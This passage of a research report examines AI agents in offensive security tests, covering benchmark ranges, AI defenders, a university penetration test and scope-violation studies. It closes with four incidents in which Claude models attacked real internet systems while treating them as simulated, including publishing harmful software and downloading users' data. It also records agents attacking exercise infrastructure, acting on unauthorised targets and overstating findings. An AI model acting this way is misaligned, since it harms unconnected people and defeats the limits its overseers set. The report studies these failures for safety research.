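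A configuration error made the test easier than AISI intended by letting the agents reach protected internal services from the start, without first taking over a machine at the edge of the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares this to starting with an intruder already inside. The results are therefore better evidence of how well agents move through a network than of how well they break into one. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately in the next version.

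Other conditions differed from those at a real company. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards and some Windows protections that did not work well on the simulated machines, and the systems lacked the most recent security updates. The network had no cloud services, real users or accumulated clutter. Its small size could have helped or hindered the agents, since they had less to map but also fewer ways in. The agents had no internet access. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI had restricted it after agents in its July 2026 range runs acted against real people.

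A commercial test produced similar evidence. Irregular's CyScenarioBench scenarios test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, including planning, adapting and recovering from failures. Average success was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, although the two models were only six percentage points apart on Irregular's single network challenges. The larger gap is consistent with the arithmetic, by which a small difference on short tasks can become a large one on long tasks, but the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways.

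### Why some agents stall after the first machine

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined where unsuccessful agents went wrong, which a success rate does not show. It used eight ranges with a total of 156 internal hosts, of which only 43 were on an intended path and the other 113 were decoys or supporting services. The agent started with the addresses of one or more entry points and had to take over as many machines as possible within 500 steps and two hours.

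The researchers also tested the agent with more information at the start. At the second level of help, it received a map of the subnets and the machines connecting them. At the third, it also received specific information about weaknesses. The table gives the share of tasks each system completed, averaged over three attempts.

| Model | Entry points only | With a map | With a map and specific weaknesses |
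|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |
| Average of the six | 14.8% | 13.9% | 23.0% |

The map made almost no difference, probably because agents could already find machines but couldn't tell which ones mattered, and the map didn't help with that. Specific information about weaknesses helped much more, but it also made the attacks easier, so the improvement can't be attributed to better orientation alone.

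Liu and colleagues identify two habits that held agents back. Agents spent many steps on machines with no usable weakness, where an experienced tester would have judged early which machines were promising. They also failed to search the machines they had taken over. In one range, the path led through a company wiki that held credentials for another system. Agents took over the wiki server but did not search it systematically, so they never found the rest of the path. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for penetration testing, failed in the same way.

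GPT-5.5 did better on another range because it avoided both mistakes for a while. It dismissed several unproductive targets, took over a machine, and searched a database there, which held a login for a system in the next subnet. From that system, it reached a third part of the network, where it stalled after failing to obtain a credential it needed for the final steps.

This looks like a more basic version of what Engländer and colleagues found, since the agents here often didn't look for useful information, rather than seeing it and not following it up. The instructions may partly explain this. Agents were told that reaching more hosts usually scored better than gaining full control of one, and were urged to "keep moving". An agent following that advice might well leave a machine before searching it properly.

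GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of tasks in an average attempt and 43.9% in at least one of three attempts. If every task had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, three attempts would have completed about 68%. The much smaller gain suggests that GPT-5.5 was consistently unlikely to complete many of the tasks it failed. Chance still affected the results on some tasks. For example, GPT-5.5 failed to take over one machine with an existing tool, but succeeded in another attempt by writing its own.

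These numbers are from June 2026 and probably understate what later models can do. The two-hour limit was also tight, since the six systems used between 81 and 111 minutes on average. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took more than seven times as long as that limit. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons, so its percentages describe only the remaining runs.

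### When the network responds

The main criticism of cyber ranges is that they make attacks too easy. Designers usually plant a path to the goal, nobody defends the network, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI acknowledged that all of this is true of The Last Ones. A planted path also makes orientation easier, because an agent that expects a way through can keep looking for it. On a well-protected network, the agent may instead have to recognize that no such path exists.

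Zero Energy removed the planted path, but it still had no people or AI systems responding to the attack. That matters because agents often act in ways that defenders could detect. In AgentCyberRange, they repeatedly triggered honeypots, which are decoy systems that reveal intruders. Some of those ranges included a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious activity, but the study did not compare the same ranges with and without one.

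Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues made that comparison by adding AI defenders to networks that an AI attacker had already gotten through. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. On two networks from the Carnegie Mellon collection, it had an hour to capture as many flags as it could. Without a defender, it captured all 6 flags on a network of 6 hosts and 20 of 30 on a network of 30 hosts. A defender guarding one important machine made only a modest difference, because the attacker could usually go around it and still captured 4 flags on the smaller network and 18 to 21 on the larger one. When defenders covered every machine, the attacker captured no flags on either network.

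Those zeros don't show that the defenders had found a workable way to protect the network. On the larger network, the defenders blocked connections so broadly that every server became unreachable, which would shut out the company's staff and customers as well as an attacker. The scores counted flags and did not measure whether the network still worked for its users.

Tests on two professional ranges were more realistic. The defender had administrative credentials, full documentation of the network and a 30-minute head start, while the attacker had to discover the network as it went. On a range that simulated a technology company with no defender, the attacker gained control of 11 of 13 hosts in 4 hours 11 minutes. When Opus 4.6 defended the network, the attacker still gained control of the company's central account system, but it took 12 hours 9 minutes and reached only 6 hosts. The defender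 had changed important passwords but left its monitoring system poorly protected, which allowed the attacker to recover.

On the other range, which simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker took over no hosts against a defender in a test that lasted less than seven hours. Without a defender, it succeeded completely, but this took about 48 hours over five sessions. In the first of those sessions, which lasted just over four hours, it took over only 3 hosts. The defender's effect was therefore probably real but smaller than the researchers' comparison of complete success with zero suggests.

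A second defender makes the cause harder to identify. Alias2-mini, a smaller model, also kept the attacker out of the healthcare and government range, even though it put many of its precautions on the wrong machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute that result mainly to existing security measures. At the technology company, where the defender's choices mattered more, alias2-mini made no measurable difference. It eventually locked itself out of its own computer, and the attacker again took over 11 hosts.

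The researchers argue that ranges with AI defenders will remain challenging as models improve, because attackers and defenders will improve together. The experiments don't establish this. On the Carnegie Mellon networks, Alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but matched Opus 4.6 as a defender, so attack and defence clearly required different levels of skill there. A better model might improve much more at one than at the other. No published test has put the most capable attackers of late 2026 against these defenders.

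The experiments partly answer the criticism by showing that an attacker's noise matters when a defender is monitoring the network. On the healthcare and government range, the Opus 4.6 defender detected the attack after 32 minutes, by which time the monitoring system had recorded 4,157 alerts. Sixteen minutes later, the defender had shut the attacker out. The attacker spent the remaining six hours trying to get around the block.

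Orientation is also harder in a responsive network than in a static one, because the attacker's map can become wrong while it is still in use. A password or route that worked an hour ago may no longer work, and the attacker has to work out whether it made a mistake or the defender changed something.

During development, some blocked agents began targeting the systems that ran the exercise, including the defender's machine. They had correctly worked out that they could reach these systems, but attacking them was outside the exercise, so the researchers had to write explicit limits into the instructions.

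## Real networks and cloud accounts

Companies regularly commission penetration tests of their own systems, and researchers can use the same arrangement to study agents on systems that weren't built as tests. A working network has years of clutter and no planted route through it, and nobody knows all of its flaws. An agent has to decide what to investigate and when it has looked enough.

### Eight thousand hosts at a university

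The fullest comparison of agents and people on a working network is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The study used a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets. Anyone on the internet could reach seven of the subnets, while the other five required a connection through the university. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses. People and agents worked from identical virtual machines and had accounts with a student's rights.

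The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS. A supervising model keeps notes and a long task list, and starts other agents to investigate particular targets. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. When the supervisor treats its work as finished, the harness summarises its progress and starts a new session, so the work can continue for many hours. One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout. The other switched among several supervising models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the other agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten.

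Participants earned points for how severe each weakness was and how hard it was to find and exploit.

| Place | Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3–6 | Four professionals | 7–13 | 100% | 65.0–90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 8–10 | Three professionals | 4–6 | 83–100% | 39.0–53.0 |
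| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 12–13 | Two professionals | 3–4 | 75–100% | 25.4–26.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

Three more agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA, an agent for testing websites, refused the task. Incalmo, the software layer that had helped models on simulated networks, stalled during its initial reconnaissance.

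The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. The scoring somewhat favored it, because false findings were not penalized, although a real client would have to spend time checking them. It would have come third if ranked only by number of valid findings.

Lin and colleagues compared ARTEMIS's cost of $18 an hour with $60 for a professional, but $18 was the cost of the version that placed seventh. The version that placed second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the time of the researcher who watched each session. Still, an agent that performed about as well as mid-ranked professionals for $18 an hour was a notable result for 2025.

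The harness made a large difference to GPT-5's score, which was 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. But on Cybench it solved 48.6% of challenges in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap the researchers attributed to chance. ARTEMIS kept track of what had been found and what remained to be done, which matters much more among thousands of hosts than on one, though it gave GPT-5 no new knowledge of security. It also kept GPT-5 working. Codex ended its run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the professionals kept submitting findings throughout their time.

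### Where the agents lost their way

The simpler agents mostly reported what an automated scan could find, sometimes with one further check. After that, they lost track of the wider task.

ARTEMIS went deeper but often moved on from a weakness too soon, while the best professionals were more likely to keep exploring it. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a web page designed for mouse clicks. ARTEMIS, which worked through typed commands, reported minor faults in the same system but missed the serious one.

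To find out whether ARTEMIS lacked the skill to exploit the weaknesses it missed or had not noticed them, the researchers chose four that people had found and the agent had not. They gave the GPT-5 version five levels of hints for each, the vaguest of which only named the host. It found the target in 8 of 20 attempts, including at least one success for every weakness, and nearly all the successes came with the more specific hints. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent's main difficulty was recognising a weakness, not exploiting it. This agrees with the AgentCyberRange results, in which specific information about weaknesses helped agents and a map did not. However, the evidence is limited because the agent made only one attempt per hint.

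Agents also had advantages. One professional noted a promising server but never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS immediately assigned an agent to such leads and had up to eight working in parallel. Both versions of ARTEMIS also got into an old server that no professional could access. Modern browsers could not load its login page, so the professionals gave up, but ARTEMIS did not need a browser.

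The way people describe a task can also narrow an agent's search. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes a security incident at a customer of Wiz, a cloud security company. Investigators gave an agent three folders that an earlier scan had found on the affected server and asked it to work out how the intruder had got in. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without leaving those folders, and found nothing. A human investigator then searched more widely and found the cause in about five minutes.

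The human had an advantage in that comparison, having just watched the agent fail and learned where not to look. But the agent also had an hour of failures to learn from, and it kept trying variations on the same idea.

A wide scope caused the opposite problem. Wiz Research and Irregular tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten laboratory challenges, and each model solved nine when pointed at one website at a time. When the agents had to search the whole domain hosting the challenges, they solved fewer, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and seldom followed a promising lead to the end. These models date from 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra's persistence on the Zero Energy range suggests that newer models would do considerably better.

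### An unknown total

Researchers who build a range know what is in it, so they can calculate what share an agent found. On the university network, Lin and colleagues could count only what somebody reported. The ten professionals found 49 valid weaknesses among them. Most of them found the same two, but most of the other weaknesses were each found by only one or two people. Because their findings overlapped so little, there are probably many more weaknesses that they all missed. ARTEMIS's 82% therefore measures how reliable its reports were and doesn't show how much of the network it understood.

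The ranking is also less certain than the scores suggest, because it is based on one site and one scored run of each agent. The researchers acknowledge that their samples were too small for meaningful statistical tests. The winning professional had explored the public part of the network before the recorded session began, which was a head start in orientation, the skill this report examines. ARTEMIS may also have had some help, since the researchers designed one version of it after studying how another professional had worked on the same network.

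The test was easier than a real attack because the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Everyone worked for only about ten hours, whereas most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The short time may have favoured the agents, which can investigate several targets at once, or it may have hidden what ARTEMIS could have done with another week.

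### People with chatbots and agents alone

Larger comparisons of people and agents use artificial challenges. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, and none was an expert attacker. Half of them could use AI models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each of the three challenges was a complete multi-stage attack.

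Access to AI made little measurable difference. On the easiest challenge, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder challenges, with or without AI, and most estimated effects were not statistically significant. Half the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request.

RAND then gave the same challenges to agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of under $20. Participants in the trial had eight hours. The people supervising the agents supplied no useful security knowledge and stepped in only when a program hung.

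| | People in the trial | Agents in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Leading models of August 2025, as chatbots | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, in Claude Code |
| **Time** | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| **Harder challenges** | Almost nobody finished | All solved |

The retest used newer models than the trial and ran them as agents rather than chatbots. A chatbot has only the information about the machine that its user chooses to paste into the conversation, and the user has to carry out its advice. An agent can run commands and read the output itself. RAND's design can't separate the effect of running the models as agents from the effect of using better models, and probably both mattered.

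One of the agents also found and used progress that a different model had left behind on a target. Its success was therefore not independent of the earlier one, which weakens the test slightly. Finding and using that work is still a good sign for the agent's orientation, given how often the agents in Engländer and colleagues' study overlooked complete solutions.

RAND's challenges were CTF exercises without defenders. The results show how far agents had overtaken amateurs by spring 2026, but they provide very little evidence of how agents would compare with the professionals on the university network.

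### Staying in scope

Lin and colleagues report that no agent on the university network went beyond the systems it was authorised to test. The precautions were unusually thorough. The instructions listed the authorised subnets and forbade everything else, and ARTEMIS checked that each finding was in scope before submitting it. A researcher watched every session and could stop it at any time.

The result was very different with less supervision. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on a purpose-built network, part of which was out of scope. The researchers paired 40 people by experience and gave one member of each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours, and the researchers also ran the agent alone for the same time.

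| | Went out of scope | Out-of-scope attempts | Found a weakness on an internal machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 people without AI** | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| **20 people with AI** | 15 | 505 | 13 |
| **Agent alone** | Yes | 73 | No |

Four of the 20 people with AI made 87% of that group's attempts, but 11 of the other 16 also went out of scope. The agent working alone could also reach things it had no authority to touch. It produced 22 valid findings, more than the average person in either group, but it never got past the outer part of the network and so didn't reach much of what it was there to test.

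The recordings show agents exceeding their authorised scope in two ways. In one run, the participant asked the agent to check its connection to two authorised subnets, but the agent discovered a third and tested that too. In another, the agent listed an out-of-scope network among several options, the participant picked it, and the agent took the choice as authorisation. It later recognised that the network was missing from the original scope but continued because of the earlier approval. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code similarly sometimes treated earlier approvals as covering more than they did.

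Long runs probably make this worse. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience. Of the 60 who usually hand an AI a whole goal, 43% said that the AI going out of scope or past safety limits was one of their most frequent problems, compared with 6 to 26% among people who use AI in more limited ways. One respondent suggested that the limits can be lost when the harness compresses a long conversation, and that models don't always follow them even when they are still there.

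The difference between the two studies may come from the models, the harnesses, the supervision or the layout of the networks. It still shows that an agent's good conduct under constant observation is weak evidence of how it will behave when someone checks on it only occasionally.

### Access rights in a cloud account

A cloud account is a customer's share of the computers, storage and software that a provider such as Amazon rents out. Written rules determine what each person or program in the account may do. An account can have a great many rules, and rules that are each sensible can together permit something nobody intended. Suppose an office receptionist may not enter the archive but may edit the staff rota, and the guard gives the archive key to whoever the rota names. The receptionist can get in by adding their own name to the rota, even though neither rule looks dangerous by itself.

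AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (2026) describes how AISI used agents to look for such problems in its own research platform. Over two weeks, its staff tested a staging copy that was separate from the live platform and contained no real data. The copy's configuration was close enough to the live platform's that the findings applied equally to both. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that such a researcher should not be able to read.

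Several models found serious flaws. The most striking let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. Exploiting it took five steps in sequence. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought routine review would probably have missed the flaw. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

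This is better evidence of orientation than a captured flag, because the agent had to work out what the platform's controls actually allowed, which differed from what the designers intended and from what they believed. It also had to combine facts from several parts of the system.

AISI reports that every model it used found something worth fixing, and that different models suited different methods. The most capable ones combined several flaws into a longer attack. AISI does not name the models or give their success rates, so we know that one success cost £150 but not how often a model would succeed at that price. The case also covers only one platform, whose owners chose to publish the result.

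AISI's comparison of three methods is more informative. Its staff had models read the platform's source code, let agents explore the running system on their own, and had a security researcher direct an agent and approve each action. Reading the code produced the most reports of serious problems, but an experienced engineer found many of them overstated or impossible to exploit. Some described deliberate design choices, and others problems that another part of the code already prevented. Both methods that used the running system found the five-step weakness and gave more conclusive results. An agent on a running system can test its guesses by acting on them, and so catch mistakes that a model reading only the code may never discover.

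Acting on a guess also makes an agent detectable, at least in principle. AISI's basic alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one correctly identified some of it as abnormal.

### Findings that were not there

An agent can also believe things about its environment that aren't true. On the university network, 69 of the professionals' 71 submissions were valid, compared with 15 of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked because the server's reply contained a code that usually means success. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately.

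The gap between people and AI was smaller in the November 2026 experiment. Reviewers rejected 25.5% of the findings from people with AI and about 19% of those from people without it. They also rejected true findings that merely repeated or extended another one, so these rates are not directly comparable with those from the university. But the people with AI submitted about three times as many findings, and someone had to check them all. Checking was also a difficulty in a British government pilot. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, reports that nine public bodies used AI to find 407 possible weaknesses in their published code for £13,000 in tokens. The centre considered human checking essential.

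Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic gives no rates, so "frequently" could mean a tenth of the claims or most of them. The company could see how the attackers used Claude, but not everything that happened on the victims' networks.

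A false finding wastes a reviewer's time, and it can also mislead an agent working alone. An agent that wrongly believes it has a working password will plan its next steps around access it does not have. In 2025, Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models tested their hypotheses as they worked, which should catch many of these mistakes, but a success rate on a range does not measure how many false claims an agent makes along the way.

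## Four Anthropic incidents in which models misjudged where they were

An agent can be wrong about its whole environment, as well as about a detail such as a password. Between January and July 2026, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems on the internet because they took those systems for part of a security exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reconstructs the runs and describes replays of three of them with altered evidence. It also withdraws part of the explanation the company gave in July.

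### A closed exercise with an open connection

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises that Irregular built for Anthropic. The instructions gave the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and a flag to retrieve from it. They also wrongly stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, which left the exercise machines with a live connection that neither knew about. The instructions also did not define the exercise's scope, so a model that found a new system had no list to check it against.

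The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models. This is standard in such tests, because testers want to measure what the model itself can do. In each run, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching 141,006 runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the search missed a batch of runs that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic came across the batch in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A much wider search of 481 million records then found nothing else as serious.

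We can't tell from these searches how often models make such mistakes. The four incidents consist of seven runs, but Anthropic does not say in how many other runs a model had a working connection, or noticed one and left it alone.

### Four different mistakes

| Model | Its mistake | What ended the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Called the real internet a simulation | The session timed out |
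| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a copy | The model recognised a real company |
| Opus 4.7 | Saw that its target was real but assumed it was authorised | The target stopped responding |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took an outside organisation's machine for part of the exercise | The model ran out of tokens |

Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at its 30th action. By about the 70th, it had decided to publish harmful software on PyPI, the public repository for Python programs. At the 81st, it remarked that the site's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it reasoned that publishing there would be a real attack and therefore wrong, but then convinced itself that the site was simulated. According to the July account, it concluded this because it did not recognise the authorities vouching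 for its secure connections and because the computers gave the year as 2026. The authorities and the date were both genuine. A model's training data ends some time before anyone uses the model, so the actual date can seem fake to it.

Mythos 5 continued for another 1,800 actions. It tried to find money to pay for a service it needed, which few exercises would require. The software was online for less than an hour, but 15 outside systems ran it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. When automated security scanners installed the software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

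The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, worked as intended until the environment automatically shut down its target after 24 hours. The model went looking for the target and found the internet. It then used about 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether this internet was real. Security certificates that exactly matched the genuine ones suggested that it was, but some replies seemed to arrive too fast to have travelled any distance. The model concluded that it was in a sealed, future-dated copy of the whole internet. It mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets, attacked several and got into one. About 600 actions after reaching its conclusion, it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

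The fictional company in Claude Opus 4.7's exercise had almost the same name as a real one. After about 1,800 fruitless actions against the intended target, the model found the real company's website and noted that it was real. It attacked the site anyway, downloaded users' data and apparently deleted an account. It reasoned that the site must belong to the exercise because it had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network. Irregular's exercise was run four times with this model, and the model attacked the same company in all four runs.

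The early version of Claude Opus 4.6, from January, accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in the harness blocked the command. The model tried to give up seven more times, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Between attempts, it found an outside organisation's machine, decided it was part of the exercise, took control of it and read one person's private information. Only 1% of its reasoning passages mentioned that the machine might belong to someone unconnected with the exercise, and none considered whether the model had permission. Anthropic has not replayed this run, which it found late and which involved an unfinished version of an older model.

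In at least three of the four incidents, the model strayed after its intended route to the flag had failed or disappeared. People doing the exercise would probably have reported the fault, but these models had no one to report it to during the run, and the one that tried to quit could not.

### The same evidence, in and out of context

In a replay experiment, researchers cut off the record of a run at some point, often change part of it, and have the model continue from there many times. They can also pause the record and ask the model a question. For the longer replays, Anthropic used another Claude model to simulate replies from outside systems and a grading model to classify what happened.

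The researchers wanted to know whether the models could recognise the signs of a real system. They showed the outputs each model had received, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model and asked whether each output came from a real or simulated system.

| Model | Outputs judged real when shown singly | Outputs judged real during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% |
| Internal research model | 66% | 31% |

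During the run, Mythos 5 described 72% of the outputs as parts of the simulation and took no position on 27%. If both sets of figures cover the same outputs, it called at least half of them simulated even though a fresh copy judged those same outputs real. The internal model labelled 38% of its evidence as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. Its figures cover only the period when it was deliberately investigating the question, which partly explains why it did better.

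Bias explains only part of the gap, however. The fresh copies saw each output without the earlier context, which included the instructions describing the exercise as a simulation with no internet access. An agent with reason to trust those instructions should be harder to convince that it is on the real internet. Suppose the instructions leave it 99% sure that it is in a simulation, which is odds of 99 to 1. If each new output is twice as likely to occur on the real internet as in a simulation, and the outputs are independent, seven of them are enough to make the real internet the more likely explanation, because 2⁷ is 128. The agent should therefore change its mind after dozens of odd outputs, but not after one.

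The outputs were not independent, since a good enough copy of the internet would explain all of them. But building a copy that good for a single exercise would be extravagant, and the two models seem to have given this little weight. When the researchers replayed the internal model's investigation, it concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

In another version of that replay, the researchers gave the internal model only unmistakable evidence that its surroundings were real. The model recognized this and never attacked those systems. But in every replay it continued the task by looking for another target that might be simulated. Anthropic points out that a model searching this way is likely to eventually mistake a real system for a simulated one.

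### How the doubt faded

The researchers paused the Mythos 5 record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, to track its stated view over time. Shortly after it committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged a possible effect in about 88% of answers. That share stayed near 60% until about the 170th action, then fell to about 15% by the 250th. The share was close to zero when the model published the software.

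The harness compacted the conversation twice during the run, replacing a long history with a summary so that the model could continue. The rate at which the model acknowledged real effects fell to almost zero after the first compaction and jumped back to about 40% after the second. So the model's judgement of where it was depended partly on what each summary happened to preserve.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question presented its answer as a private note that operators would not see (27%, compared with 13% of ordinary answers). When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it backtracked and said its surroundings were certainly simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or limited what it was doing. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when challenged.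 Even a 1% chance of attacking a stranger's system is a good reason to check first.

The internal model admitted bias more readily. When asked whether it had treated the evidence unevenly, it admitted at least some bias in every answer and full bias in 60%. In 28%, it also reversed its conclusion and judged the environment to be real. But the question was leading, because it described the uneven treatment in detail before asking whether that was biased, so in some answers the model may have just been going along with the question.

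### Stronger hints and plain statements

The most important replays tested whether a model's actions depended on whether it thought its environment was real. For Mythos 5, the researchers chose two points, one while it was still exploring and one just before it committed to its plan. They edited the output preceding each point to make the internet look more real or more simulated.

At the later point, signs of reality increased how often Mythos 5 said the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays whether the evidence looked real, looked simulated or was unchanged. At the earlier point, it did so in between 74% and 89% of replays in all three conditions.

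The result establishes that Mythos 5 went ahead without settling whether the target was real. Five times in the record, it met a sign that the target was real and noted that its next step would work either way, although none of those steps was harmful in itself. The result does not establish that Mythos 5 knew the target was real and didn't care. A model whose estimate rises from 2% to 20% will mention the possibility far more often, but it may still think a simulation much more likely.

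The effect was much larger when the researchers added a line to the output saying that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. In every replay, Mythos 5 then stopped trying to publish through the original route, and in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

The internal model rarely repeated its decision to stop when researchers replayed the run from the moment it recognised the real company. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, and in none when the researchers substituted a made-up name. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 400 about 90% of the time. If the same reasoning led it to the same decision each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

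The researchers also inserted sentences into this model's reasoning. A sentence saying the situation was real made the model back off every time, and one saying it was simulated made the model continue every time. A neutral sentence raised the rate to 14%, so interrupting the reasoning had a small effect by itself.

For Opus 4.7, which already knew that its target was real, evidence of reality made no difference. Evidence about authority did.

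| Change to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| Notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Message from the user forbidding access | 0% |

With the notice in place, nearly all the remaining activity was reading, such as browsing public pages. Opus 4.7 seems to have gone wrong because it rarely raised the question of permission itself. It questioned who owned the site or whether it had authority in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked directly, it said 75% of the time that it was authorised, but when they then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had. Its estimates of the probability that the site belonged to an unconnected company averaged 25%. An agent that attacks despite such an estimate is careless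 as well as mistaken about where it is.

### Reminders wear off

The researchers suspected that the models continued partly because they had already started. To test this, they inserted a message near a harmful step in the Mythos 5 record, stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model must not interact with any others. They varied how many turns the model took between reading the message and reaching the decision.

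| Turns between the reminder and the decision | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the internal model and Opus 4.7. The steepest fall came after a single turn. The experiment stopped at three turns, so it can't show whether the effect levels off near 40% or disappears over the hundreds of turns in a real run.

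The result weakens the July account's suggestion that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the instructions had clearly said which systems were in scope. Those instructions would have been about 1,800 actions old by the time Opus 4.7 found the real company. On the other hand, a scope given at the start might prevent the momentum from building, whereas the reminders in the experiment had to overcome it. Nobody has published a replay of these runs with a proper scope in the original instructions. A penetration tester in Yu and colleagues' survey described a similar loss of limits in long runs.

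Letting the model quit worked better in one respect. The researchers changed the internal model's instructions so that, if a fault made the task impossible, it could end the task without penalty by giving a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that started shortly after its target disappeared. It gave up within ten turns in 40% of the replays that started when it was already weighing whether the internet was real. An exit is most useful before the agent has begun to look for alternatives. The early Opus 4.6 tried and failed eight times to quit its task, so a working exit might have prevented that incident too.

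### Later models in the same situations

Anthropic replayed key decisions with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it held back on the next turn in about 23% of replays, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. At the point where Opus 4.7 first found the real company, it held back in about 17% of replays, Opus 5 in just under half and Mythos 5.1 in about 82%. The newer models held back less often in the internal model's run. Mythos 5.1 held back from attacking the neighbouring machines in about 75% of replays, but Opus 5 almost never did. After the internal model had recognised a real company, Mythos 5.1 backed off within ten turns in about 14% of replays, the highest rate among nine models.

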